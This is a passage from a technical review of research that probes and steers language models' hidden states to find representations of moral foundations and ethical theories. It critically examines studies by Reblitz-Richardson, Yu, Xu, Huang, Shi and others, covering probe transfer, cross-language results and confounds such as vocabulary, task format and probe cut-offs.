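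Each foundation's probe had 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. Errors of this size make directions look more distinct than they are. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, a true cosine of 0.41 between two foundations would appear as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 0.26. But directions with a cosine of 0.41 are still far from identical, and the same pattern appeared in two larger OLMo models, so the finding that the directions differ is more secure than the exact cosine.

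Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer and takes this to rule out collapse. This is weak evidence against collapse, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, which removes whatever they share. Six almost identical directions with small, unrelated differences would also span five dimensions.

To compare directions from different texts, Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set in OLMo-2 7B from 30 scenarios written by psychologists, five per foundation. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty), while directions for different foundations within each dataset had mean cosines of about 0.4 and 0.6. On average, then, the direction for care was more similar to the other directions from the same texts than to the direction for care from other texts. Much of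 each direction evidently depends on the texts used to compute it, even though five scenarios per foundation are very few and the method's shared baseline raises the cosines within a dataset.

### Agreement with human labels

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict ordinary text. The other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

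Yu and colleagues collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five foundations, leaving out liberty. In one care scenario, a boy on the subway chuckles at an amputee. They also collected about 200 scenarios on social norms, which are matters of convention rather than morality. To get a foundation's direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for social norms from the average for the foundation. The subtraction should cancel what immoral and merely unconventional behaviour have in common.

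Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, posts about the foundation tended to score higher along its direction than posts in the social-norm group. The difference was modest. The probability that a random post about the foundation outscored a random comparison post typically ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same posts were used to choose the best layer for each foundation. On average, the order was reversed at a third of the layers in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

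The labels record which moral concern a post raises, not whether anyone in it acted rightly. A match between the directions and the labels therefore shows only that the models' representations distinguish subject matter much as people do.

Since the pretrained models already separated the foundations, training to predict text is enough to produce these directions. Later training had no consistent effect on the separation. It made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama models, later training made the directions more reliable, reducing the share of layers with a reversed order from 33% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

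Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested whether 23 models represent each virtue and its vice as opposites. They took the clearest examples of each virtue and vice from a set of everyday actions that crowd workers had judged, and averaged the models' hidden states for those examples after subtracting the overall average. Opposites should have a negative cosine between their averages. The cosine was negative for sanctity and degradation in all 23 models, with a mean of −0.75. But the mean was 0.65 for authority and subversion, and 0.31 for care and harm. Obeying a teacher and defying one are both about authority, and in most models that similarity seems to outweigh the moral difference.

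Li and colleagues also tested whether models represent differences of degree, such as that between a slap and a killing. Within each category, they correlated an action's closeness to the category's average with the strength of the human judgment. The correlation at the best layer averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. However, each judgment came from a single person, and noisy labels would lower the correlation regardless of what the models represent.

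These weak results are compatible with the perfect or near-perfect accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's probes. Telling a sentence about betrayal from a neutral sentence on the same topic is much easier than telling betrayal from subversion, or a serious betrayal from a trivial one.

### The predicted groups

If models organised morality as the theory predicts, directions within each group, individual-protecting or community-binding, would be closer to each other than to directions in the other group. In one middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine similarity was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them.

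Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted division with every other way of splitting six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions in total, so even if the predicted one had fitted best, the p-value would have been 1/10, too high to support the theory at the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest p-value in OLMo-2 1B was 0.40. This result provides no evidence for the grouping, but a small effect could still exist.

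Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in pairs and also failed to find the predicted groups. Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

The OLMo results are similar to these in that loyalty and authority are close, and care and sanctity are outliers. Reblitz-Richardson did find care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern the protection of something vulnerable. But at the last layer, the two had a cosine of only 0.20, compared with 0.42 for loyalty and authority, so they may have ended up together because neither is close to anything else.

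The foundations may not be the main way in which models organise moral texts. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the hidden states of moral sentences without using labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Dilemmas

In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson collected 20 such dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations and trained a probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from neutral sentences.

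The question was whether the resulting direction d could be built from the directions for the two foundations involved. These two directions span a plane. If e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that plane, the share of d that lies in it is

S = (d · e₁)² + (d · e₂)²

A share of 1 would mean that d is a combination of only the two foundations. The mean share was 0.118, about 2.7 times the 0.044 for planes spanned by two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Both figures come from the best layer for each pair. Averaged over all layers, they are 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3.

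The directions for dilemmas therefore reflect which concerns are present, but this explains only about a tenth of them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest encodes the conflict, so that the model represents moral tension before any judgment. Much of the rest could instead reflect style, since the dilemmas are brief stories and the single-foundation texts are plain statements. The two foundations contributed about equally to the part inside the plane, so neither concern dominated. Stories with two concerns but no conflict, such as one in which a nurse relieves a patient's pain by following the rules, might give the same result and would make a good control.

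### Steering by foundation

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect a model's answers to a standard moral foundations questionnaire. They added or subtracted each direction at up to a fifth of the typical length of a hidden state, and calculated the model's expected rating from the probabilities of the possible answers. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the score for that foundation almost in proportion to the strength, and subtracting it lowered the score. General knowledge, measured in 11 of the models, declined very little.

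The result shows that the directions can influence answers, but it is weaker evidence that each direction is specific to its foundation. Yu and colleagues measured each direction's effect on the score for the same foundation, at the layer where the effect was strongest, so a direction that raised all ratings would also have passed the test.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers steered the models along a direction from authority to care and had them answer a questionnaire about general values, scored to cancel out any tendency to give high ratings. The predicted effect was higher scores for concern for others and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases, but the cases are not independent because two of the six scores are composites that include other scores. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in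 the predicted liberal direction.

### English and Chinese

Comparing languages can help separate moral content from particular words. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1 using English and Chinese sentences. They divided each of five moral foundations into a virtue and a vice to get ten classes. A single linear probe identified the correct class for 65.6% of English sentences and about 63% of Chinese ones, compared with about 10% by guessing.

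They also trained probes in one language and tested them in the other. Probes for the vice of degradation transferred well in both directions, while those for cheating, subversion and the virtue of loyalty transferred poorly in both. Other probes transferred well in only one direction. Probes for care were 28 percentage points more accurate from Chinese to English than the reverse, and probes for the virtue of sanctity were 30 points more accurate from English to Chinese. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese representation of care is broader than the English one because it includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence.

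The data allow a simpler explanation. Hu and colleagues had another model write the sentences around keywords from an English and a Chinese dictionary of moral terms, and the dictionaries categorize terms differently. The Chinese one lists an expression for incorruptibility under loyalty, where an English speaker would expect fairness. It also lists "demonstration", meaning a protest, as a vice against authority. A probe for loyalty trained on one list should do badly on the other even if Llama represents both languages the same way.

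Probes trained on plain sentences often misclassified Reblitz-Richardson's dilemma stories, yet their directions ranked over 90% of the dilemmas above the matching neutral sentences. The directions were still useful, but the cut-off had shifted. Accuracy across languages also depends on the cut-off, so a similar shift could be another cause of the asymmetry, even if the concepts are equally broad.

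Hu and colleagues steered the model using the difference between the averages for a virtue and its vice, which should cancel their common subject and leave the moral contrast. Adding the vector for care raised the proportion of virtuous continuations from 65% to 92%, and subtracting it lowered the proportion to 20%. But the vectors were not fully separate. Those for fairness and loyalty also raised the probe's score for respect for authority. When the researchers inserted the authority vector into a prompt asking the model to name the moral concept, the model output "Justice", as it did for the fairness vector.

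### From geometry to pluralism

Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support pluralist theories of morality over those that reduce it to harm. They caution in an appendix, however, that the distances between foundations do not directly test Moral Foundations Theory. Another problem with the argument is that separate directions may only reflect differences in vocabulary.

Imagine a program that counts words and has no other information about a text. It represents each text by seven numbers: a count of words typical of each of the six foundations, and a count of emotional words. Suppose that a text about care has, on average, one more care word than its neutral counterpart and 0.6 more emotional words, and that the same holds for the other foundations. The directions for care and fairness are then

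(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6)

and their cosine is 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26. Every other pair has the same cosine. A word counter can therefore reproduce the integration that Reblitz-Richardson found.

Several details suggest that vocabulary plays a large part. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were at least 94% accurate after the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, where the model has done little to combine words into larger meanings, and the mean cosine there was already 0.22. Yu and colleagues also decomposed their directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, called features. Some features close to the care direction responded to descriptions of suffering. But one feature close to the authority direction responded to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one close to the sanctity direction responded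 to a passage on how the body breaks down a drug.

The written words themselves cannot be the whole explanation, because some probes transferred between English and Chinese, which have few written words in common. The probes could still be responding to the meanings of individual words, such as "filthy" and its Chinese equivalent. A better test would include one story that describes a betrayal without the usual words for loyalty or treachery, and another that uses those words although nobody betrays anyone.

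A model could pass this test without having a moral outlook. Texts about purity differ from texts about loyalty in their subjects, settings and typical characters, and representing these differences would help a model predict text.

Finding several moral directions in a model would not be evidence against a theory that reduces morality to harm. Defenders of such a theory accept that treason and blasphemy are different subjects, but claim that people condemn both because they perceive harm in them. The component that all six moral foundations share could represent this perceived harm. Researchers could test this by checking whether the shared component matches a direction for harm, and whether removing it changes how the model classifies harmless acts of disloyalty.

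The same goes for ethical theories. Utilitarians can distinguish cruelty from betrayal and still judge both by their effects on well-being. Conversely, someone who thinks loyalty, fairness and welfare each matter in their own right must still weigh them to reach a verdict, so a researcher who looked only at the verdicts would find a single axis.

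## Probes trained to tell ethical theories apart

A model can distinguish care from loyalty without representing what any ethical theory implies about either. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality to test whether a model represents these separately in its hidden states or reduces them all to a single scale of acceptability.

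### Five probes in six models

Xu and colleagues took their labels from the five subsets of the ETHICS benchmark, one subset per theory. The six models ranged in size from Gemma-3-4B, without instruction training, to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a scenario and a question and ended with a request for answer A or B. They left the theories' names out of the prompts because a model that responds well to "use deontology" may only be good at following instructions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token and trained a logistic probe for each subset at every layer.

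The probes' peak accuracy on new items from their own subset was roughly 0.83 to 0.93 in the models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and close to 0.95 in the two largest. Accuracy levelled off at around layer 20 in the smaller models but kept rising until about layer 60 in the largest. The virtue probes usually peaked earliest, and the utilitarian probes were the least accurate. The probes also worked in Gemma, so pretraining is enough to produce whatever they detect.

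In their main test, of transfer, Xu and colleagues applied a probe trained on one subset, unchanged, to another. They reasoned that if a model had only one scale of acceptability, a probe trained on any subset should work on all of them. The deontology probe classified 67% of virtue items correctly, but the commonsense probe classified only 51% of justice items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Transfer was best about 65% of the way through the layers in every model and declined after that.

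Even the deontology probe's 67% accuracy on virtue scenarios may be worse than giving the same answer every time. For each scenario, Hendrycks and colleagues collected one trait that fits and four that don't. If the test items kept that proportion, always answering "does not fit" would be right about 80% of the time.

The pattern also varied between models. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the other subsets scored close to chance on virtue items. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the commonsense probe failed on every other subset, which Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute to Chinese philosophical traditions in the model's training data. But the two Qwen models, which are also Chinese, had a different weakness, with the virtue subset isolated from the others.

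### What a failed transfer can show

Xu and colleagues conclude that the uneven transfer rules out a single dimension of good and bad. But a probe consists of a direction and a cut-off, and either can cause transfer to fail.

Suppose that a model does have just one direction for acceptability, and that the wording of justice items adds 5 to every score along it. The commonsense probe's scores, w·h + b, might then look like this:

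| | Commonsense items | Justice items |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2 | 7 |
| Unacceptable | −2 | 3 |

For commonsense items, the probe gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.88 when the item is acceptable and 0.12 when it is not, so it makes no mistakes. For justice items the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.95, so the probe classifies everything as acceptable and is right half the time. Yet every acceptable justice item still scores higher along the probe's direction than every unacceptable one. The model in this example has a single scale, but the transfer test produces the low accuracy that is supposed to rule out a single scale.

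Xu and colleagues also report that probes stayed confident where their transfer failed. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a probe's confidence in its predictions and the share of them that are correct, was above 0.4. The example shows the same pattern, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.5 on justice items, a gap of 0.48. Xu and colleagues take the high confidence as a sign that the theories share features in the hidden states. A shifted cut-off would also produce it, and such shifts do happen, as when Reblitz-Richardson's probes misclassified many dilemma stories that their directions ranked correctly. Under either explanation, a probe's overconfidence does not show that the model is overconfident about ethics.

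Asymmetric transfer is also weak evidence of separate directions. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't explain why a probe trained on deontology would transfer better to virtue ethics than the reverse. The cause must be something else, such as the probes' cut-offs, the balance of labels or the spread of the hidden states. A more informative transfer matrix would report AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

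### Five theories or five tasks

There is a more basic problem with the comparison, which is that the five subsets set five different tasks. These are the texts and questions in the prompts:

| Subset | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A request with an excuse, or a role with a supposed duty | "Should this scenario occur?" |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | "Which is preferable?" |
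| Virtue ethics | A behaviour and a character trait | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" |
| Justice | A reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about desert | "Is this scenario just?" |
| Commonsense | A first-person account of an act | "Is this morally acceptable?" |

The tasks would differ even without any ethical content. For example, a researcher could ask a model which of two lakes is deeper, whether "metallic" describes a spoon, and whether a flat tyre is a good explanation for being late. Probes trained on these questions would probably transfer badly to one another, but this wouldn't show that the model represents rival theories. Running non-moral tasks in the same five formats would show how much of the transfer matrix is due to the formats alone.

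The utilitarian subset is the clearest case. Xu and colleagues randomly made the more pleasant scenario option A or option B, so that a probe couldn't succeed by always favouring one position. The probe's output is therefore the probability that option A is the more pleasant. If a model had a single scale of goodness, g, the correct answer to a deontology item would depend on g(x), the goodness of one scenario, while the correct answer to a utilitarian item would depend on g(A) − g(B). There would be no reason to expect a probe trained on one to work on the other, even though the model had only one scale. The need to compare two texts could also explain why the utilitarian probes were the least accurate.

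To separate theory from task, researchers would have to keep the text and the question fixed and change only the theory used to label the text. The lie to the man with the sword would appear twice, labelled permissible on utilitarian grounds and wrong on Kantian grounds. ETHICS cannot provide such pairs because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out contested cases.

### When two probes disagree

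Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarian probes predicts inconsistent behaviour. Let p_d and p_u be the two probes' predicted probabilities for the same scenario. The confidence of a probe is its distance from an even split, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

c = 2|p − 0.5|

The conflict score multiplies the disagreement by the lower of the two confidences:

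C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

If p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If p_u is 0.45, the utilitarian probe's confidence drops to 0.1 and C falls to 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. C reaches its maximum of 1 when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. It can be above zero even when both probes predict the same label. For example, C is 0.125 when p_d = 1 and p_u = 0.75.

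They computed the score at 90% of the network's depth and selected scenarios with scores in the top and bottom quarters. Each model answered each scenario ten times, with a setting that makes its word choice more random. The entropy of the answers measures how much they varied. It is 0 if all ten are the same, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split, and 1 for a five-to-five split.

Answers varied more when conflict was higher in all three models tested. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which corresponds to 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. These figures are probably somewhat high, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. In Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 selected scenarios gave usable data.

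Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have two conflicting internal signals and, in effect, choose between them at random. That interpretation requires the probes to measure what two theories imply about the same scenario. But each ETHICS item belongs to one subset, so at least one of the two probes is always applied to a type of item it wasn't trained on. Since the probes still give confident outputs when transfer fails, a high conflict score may only mean that one of them has failed. Also, given what the labels record, p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2 mean roughly "the excuse is reasonable" and "option B is more pleasant", which are compatible.

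### The later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further experiments, and they report candidly that the results weaken their case.

When the test scenarios were reworded with their meaning unchanged, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original versions. A probe that responded to ethical content should have given nearly the same predictions for both. The probes evidently relied in part on the benchmark's phrasing, which a control task with arbitrary labels would not have revealed.

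Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose A over B but did not make their moral judgments more accurate. The probes may have found directions for the upcoming answer letter, since every prompt ended with a choice between A and B and the utilitarian labels were themselves letters. The failure may be specific to these directions, because *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a shared "endorsement" subspace that models do use in moral judgment.

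Finally, they acknowledge that difficulty, which they did not control for, could explain the link between conflict and varied answers. Their preliminary analysis suggests that complicated or ambiguous scenarios may raise both. If difficulty correlated at 0.6 with both the conflict score and entropy, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the two, the value in Mistral, even if they had no other connection.

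Some of the findings still hold. Hidden states in all six models contain information that predicts ETHICS labels on new items from the same subset. Probes trained on one subset classify items from some of the others poorly. The conflict score is associated with inconsistent answers and might serve as a warning sign if it adds information beyond simpler measures, such as how evenly the model's output probabilities are split.

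Xu and colleagues also regard the transfer patterns as robust evidence about how models structure ethics, because the patterns recur across models and don't depend on any causal claim. But probes that respond to phrasing would also transfer unevenly between datasets that are phrased differently, and would do so in every model given the same texts. The study therefore provides little support for the claim that models represent deontology and utilitarianism separately, and even less for the claim that competition between the two makes models inconsistent.

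### Theories in a model's written reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used the same task for every theory. They had models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. A second language model then read each step and divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the step drew on each.

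Three of the five theories are Kantian deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The other two base morality on agreement. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires acts to conform to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier's contractarianism derives moral rules from a bargain that rational, self-interested people would strike.

A step might receive, for example, 40 points for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics, 10 for contractualism and none for contractarianism. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict such distributions from the hidden state at the last token of the step. For a hidden state h, the probe computes

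ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per theory. The softmax function takes the exponential of each of the five scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the scored distribution y and the prediction:

D(y‖ŷ) = Σₖ yₖ ln(yₖ / ŷₖ)

The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction. For the distribution above, a prediction of 0.2 for each theory would have a divergence of 0.33, and a prediction of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 about 0.07.

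They tested the probes in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. An important baseline ignores the hidden state and always predicts the average distribution for each step. It does fairly well because the steps differ systematically. For example, utilitarianism received the most points at the third step in every model, perhaps because the phrase "multiple perspectives" prompts models to discuss costs and benefits.

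| Prediction | KL divergence, Llama | KL divergence, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Average for the step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe at its best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |

The probes' divergence was 22.2% lower than the step baseline's in Llama and 16.8% lower in Qwen. The hidden states therefore contain information about the mix of theories that the step number does not provide, although the step number alone accounts for about half of the improvement over an even split.

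The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen, but 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen came within 0.005 of the best. Qwen's probes also diverged at 23 late layers, meaning that training failed to settle on useful weights. The KL divergence exceeded 1 from layer 57 onwards and reached 11.77 at layer 78, far worse than an even split would give. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation and draw no conclusions from those layers. Qwen could therefore still have a peak in the late layers, as Llama does.

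Probes trained on one model and applied to the other had a divergence of 0.182 in both directions, worse than the step baseline. This result is weak evidence about whether the two models represent theories similarly. The entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models, so a probe would be expected to fail without some mapping between the two spaces.

The labels are also less certain than their precise numbers make them look. The leading theory at a step typically received only 35 points out of 100. Huang and colleagues report that the leader changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps, but a shift of a few points can often change it. If the leader were drawn at random each time from three equally common theories, it would change in 67% of transitions. Human annotators' distributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the scoring model's, but annotators could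 have matched the model that closely by giving every theory 20 points. For example, that even split has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with scores of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

Steering had no clear effect. Huang and colleagues computed a steering vector from the difference between responses that kept the same leading theory and responses that changed it. Before steering, the consistent responses were slightly more accurate in both models. Steering widened this accuracy gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and removed it in Llama, from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so these changes may not be due to steering.

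### Why the five-way output is not a credence

This probe's output resembles a set of credences in ethical theories more than the output of any other probe for moral concepts does. It consists of five numbers between 0 and 1, which sum to 1 because the probe uses a softmax function. The probe would also produce five such numbers for text unrelated to ethics, such as a recipe.

The meaning of the probe results depends on the labels, which describe the text. The scoring model rated what Llama or Qwen had just written by which theories it drew on. An essay that spends three paragraphs on utilitarianism before rejecting it could receive a high utilitarian score, whatever its author believes. The probe recovers some of the information about the text from the hidden state at its end.

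Two of Huang and colleagues' results show how much the scores can depend on what a model is asked to do. In the virtue items from ETHICS, which ask whether a character trait applies and so naturally lead to answers about character, virtue ethics was the leading theory at the final step in 67% of Llama's responses. In another experiment, they told three models to reason using only one theory. The models nearly always complied, and utilitarianism received an average of 76.5 points when they were told to use it. Contractarianism, which had never led at all four steps of a response without such an instruction, became the leading theory in 94% of responses when the models were told to use it.

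The mix of theories may still matter for behaviour. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 of the models' judgments with three kinds of persuasive argument each. Models reported changing their view in 88% of cases when the leading theory had varied between reasoning steps, and in 68% when it had stayed the same. The sample is small, and the three challenges to each judgment are not independent. If the difference is real, mixed reasoning may be linked to less settled verdicts, or harder scenarios may lead to both.

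### Declarations of a moral view

A credence concerns whether a theory is true, so statements that endorse or reject a theory might seem a better place to look for one than judgments about cases. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) studies such statements, which an earlier project generated with a language model. One utilitarian example is "My goal is to maximize the total amount of happiness across all people". An example of moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally right or wrong, is a statement that there is no objective standard of morality. The other three positions are deontology, virtue ethics and cultural relativism.

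For each position, they compared 300 statements that fit it with 300 that don't, using the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after its last layer. They used a search method called Deep Scan to find the hidden-state entries whose values were most unusual for the fitting statements. Of the 4,096 entries, 719 (17.6%) were found for all five moral positions, and only 15 to 57 were unique to each position. Four political positions, by contrast, shared 386 entries, and 84 to 227 were unique to each.

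Cintas and colleagues highlight the overlap between moral nihilism and utilitarianism. The two theories are incompatible, since a utilitarian thinks that causing needless suffering is wrong and a nihilist thinks that nothing is wrong. But an overlap makes sense if the entries respond to the subject of moral philosophy, because both kinds of statement are about that subject and use similar abstract terms.

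The size of the overlap is hard to interpret because it depends on the length of the lists. If each list contained a random half of the entries, about 3% of entries would appear on all five. If each contained a random 70%, about 17% would. Two directions can also use the same entries and still be very different. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) use both entries equally but are perpendicular.

The model's hidden states distinguish nihilism from the other positions. When Cintas and colleagues searched for nihilist statements among those of all five positions, 96% of the statements they picked out were nihilist, and they found 79% of all the nihilist statements. For deontology, the figures were only 44% and 66%. Nihilism can therefore differ clearly from the other positions, including utilitarianism, even though the entries overlap.

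None of this bears on which position the model accepts, if any. All the statements came from outside, and Llama only read them.

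## Experiments that separate rule-based from consequence-based judgment

Xu and colleagues trained their probes for deontology and utilitarianism on different tasks, so their results could reflect differences between the tasks rather than the theories. Two other studies provide stronger positive evidence. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) varied whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences, while keeping the balance of correct answers fixed. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) developed a way to control how often a model justifies its verdicts in utilitarian terms. Both studies also changed hidden states to test whether the answers would change too.

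### Crossing framing with verdict

A careless comparison of rules with consequences could measure strictness instead. If most of the questions about rules concerned forbidden acts and most of the questions about consequences concerned harmless ones, a probe could tell them apart by detecting only whether the answer was "unacceptable".

Shi avoided this with a factorial design, in which each framing appears equally often with each correct answer. The table shows the design applied to two of Shi's scenarios. In one, Caden sees Adrian having a panic attack in a shop. In the other, Vince, an accountant, wants some extra money.

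| Correct answer | Rule framing | Consequence framing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Given the rule that it's good to care about others, may Caden hug Adrian? | Considering the effects on those involved, may Caden hug Adrian? |
| Unacceptable | Given the rule that one shouldn't steal, may Vince take the firm's money? | Considering the effects on those involved, may Vince take the firm's money? |

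The 720 training questions, 180 per cell, come from ETHICS and from two collections of everyday norms, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, which also supply the correct answers. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi trained one probe to predict the framing and another to predict the correct answer, using the hidden state at the last token. The two weight vectors served as a framing direction and a verdict direction. These are the correlations between the training questions' scores and labels, at the best layer of each model:

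| Model | Framing score and framing | Framing score and verdict | Verdict score and verdict | Framing score and verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

If the framing probe had relied on strictness, its scores would have correlated with the verdicts, but the second column shows that they did not.

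The near-zero correlation in the last column is less informative than it seems, because the design makes the two labels uncorrelated, and any two probes that predict them well will have nearly uncorrelated scores. In Qwen, the labels leave about 19% and 27% of the variance in the two scores unexplained. Even if those unexplained parts had been perfectly correlated, they would have added only √(0.19 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23 to the correlation. Shi describes the directions as orthogonal, but the correlation between scores doesn't give the angle between the directions, because it also depends on how the hidden states are spread out.

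The verdict probe classified all 240 test questions correctly, while Qwen's own answers were correct only 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues' probes never reached 100% on ETHICS, even in models ten times larger, so the verdict probe may have found some regularity in the wording that gives the answers away. It is also possible that Qwen has the relevant information but fails to use it when answering.

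### Steering along the framing direction

To test whether the framing direction affects verdicts, Shi added it to Qwen's hidden state at the last token, or subtracted it, with a strength of about 14% of the state's typical length. The outcome measure was the log-odds of acceptance:

L = ln(P("acceptable" or "yes") / P("unacceptable" or "no"))

An increase of 2 in L multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 7.4. The last column below gives Cohen's d, which is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across questions.

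| Framing | Correct answer | Framing direction | Mean change in L | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | Added | +2.03 | 1.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | Added | +2.88 | 1.66 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | Subtracted | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | Subtracted | −1.38 | −1.14 |

These effects are large, with |d| above 1 in three of the four cells. At a lower steering strength, the framing direction changed L more than twice as much as either of two random directions. Rewriting a consequence question as a rule question changed L about as much as steering did.

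It is less clear that steering makes the model attend more to rules. That should have lowered Qwen's acceptance of acts that break the stated rule, but the second row shows the largest increase in acceptance. Shi reports that adding the direction raised acceptance in all four cells, and suggests that training on human feedback may have taught the model to associate rules with permission.

The results also contain an unexplained conflict. Adding the direction raised L by 2.03 for rule questions about acceptable acts, but in a separate test of steering at different layers, adding it at the same layer and strength lowered L by 1.08. The direction evidently influences verdicts, but it is unclear from these figures which way. More generally, a direction that detects a concept can suppress it when added to the hidden state, as *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports.

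### Questions with opposite answers

Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the two framings call for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine. A 70-year-old patient was first on the waiting list, but a 10-year-old also needs it. The question is whether it is acceptable to give the dose to the older patient. In the rule version, the doctor must follow "first come, first served", so the correct answer is "acceptable". In the consequence version, treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, so the correct answer is "unacceptable".

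These pairs come closer to a test of ethical theories than anything in ETHICS, because the scenario stays the same while the standard changes. But each question includes the consideration that decides its answer, so a model could answer correctly by following that hint, without representing what either theory implies.

Before steering, Qwen answered four of the ten rule questions and eight of the ten consequence questions correctly. Adding the framing direction corrected three answers to the rule questions and changed no other answers in either set. Shi argues that a general push towards acceptance would have changed answers under both framings.

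That doesn't follow, because steering only changes answers that were close to the boundary. Suppose L is −1.5 for one question and −5 for another. Adding 2.6, about the average shift that Shi measured for the consequence questions, raises the first to 1.1, an acceptance, but the second only to −2.4. Shi does mention that the model may have been too confident about the consequence questions for steering to change its answers. The sample is also very small. If three of the twenty answers had changed at random, all three would have been answers to rule questions about 10% of the time.

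### Sensitivity to style

The ten pairs belong to a set of 32 questions whose phrasing does not occur in the training data. Shi used the set to check whether the framing probe had learned more than the wording of the templates, and compared the probe with classifiers that use only words as input.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar templates | Accuracy on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using single words | 100% | 50.0% |
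| Classifier using word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-written keyword list | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Probe on hidden states | 100% | 59.4% |

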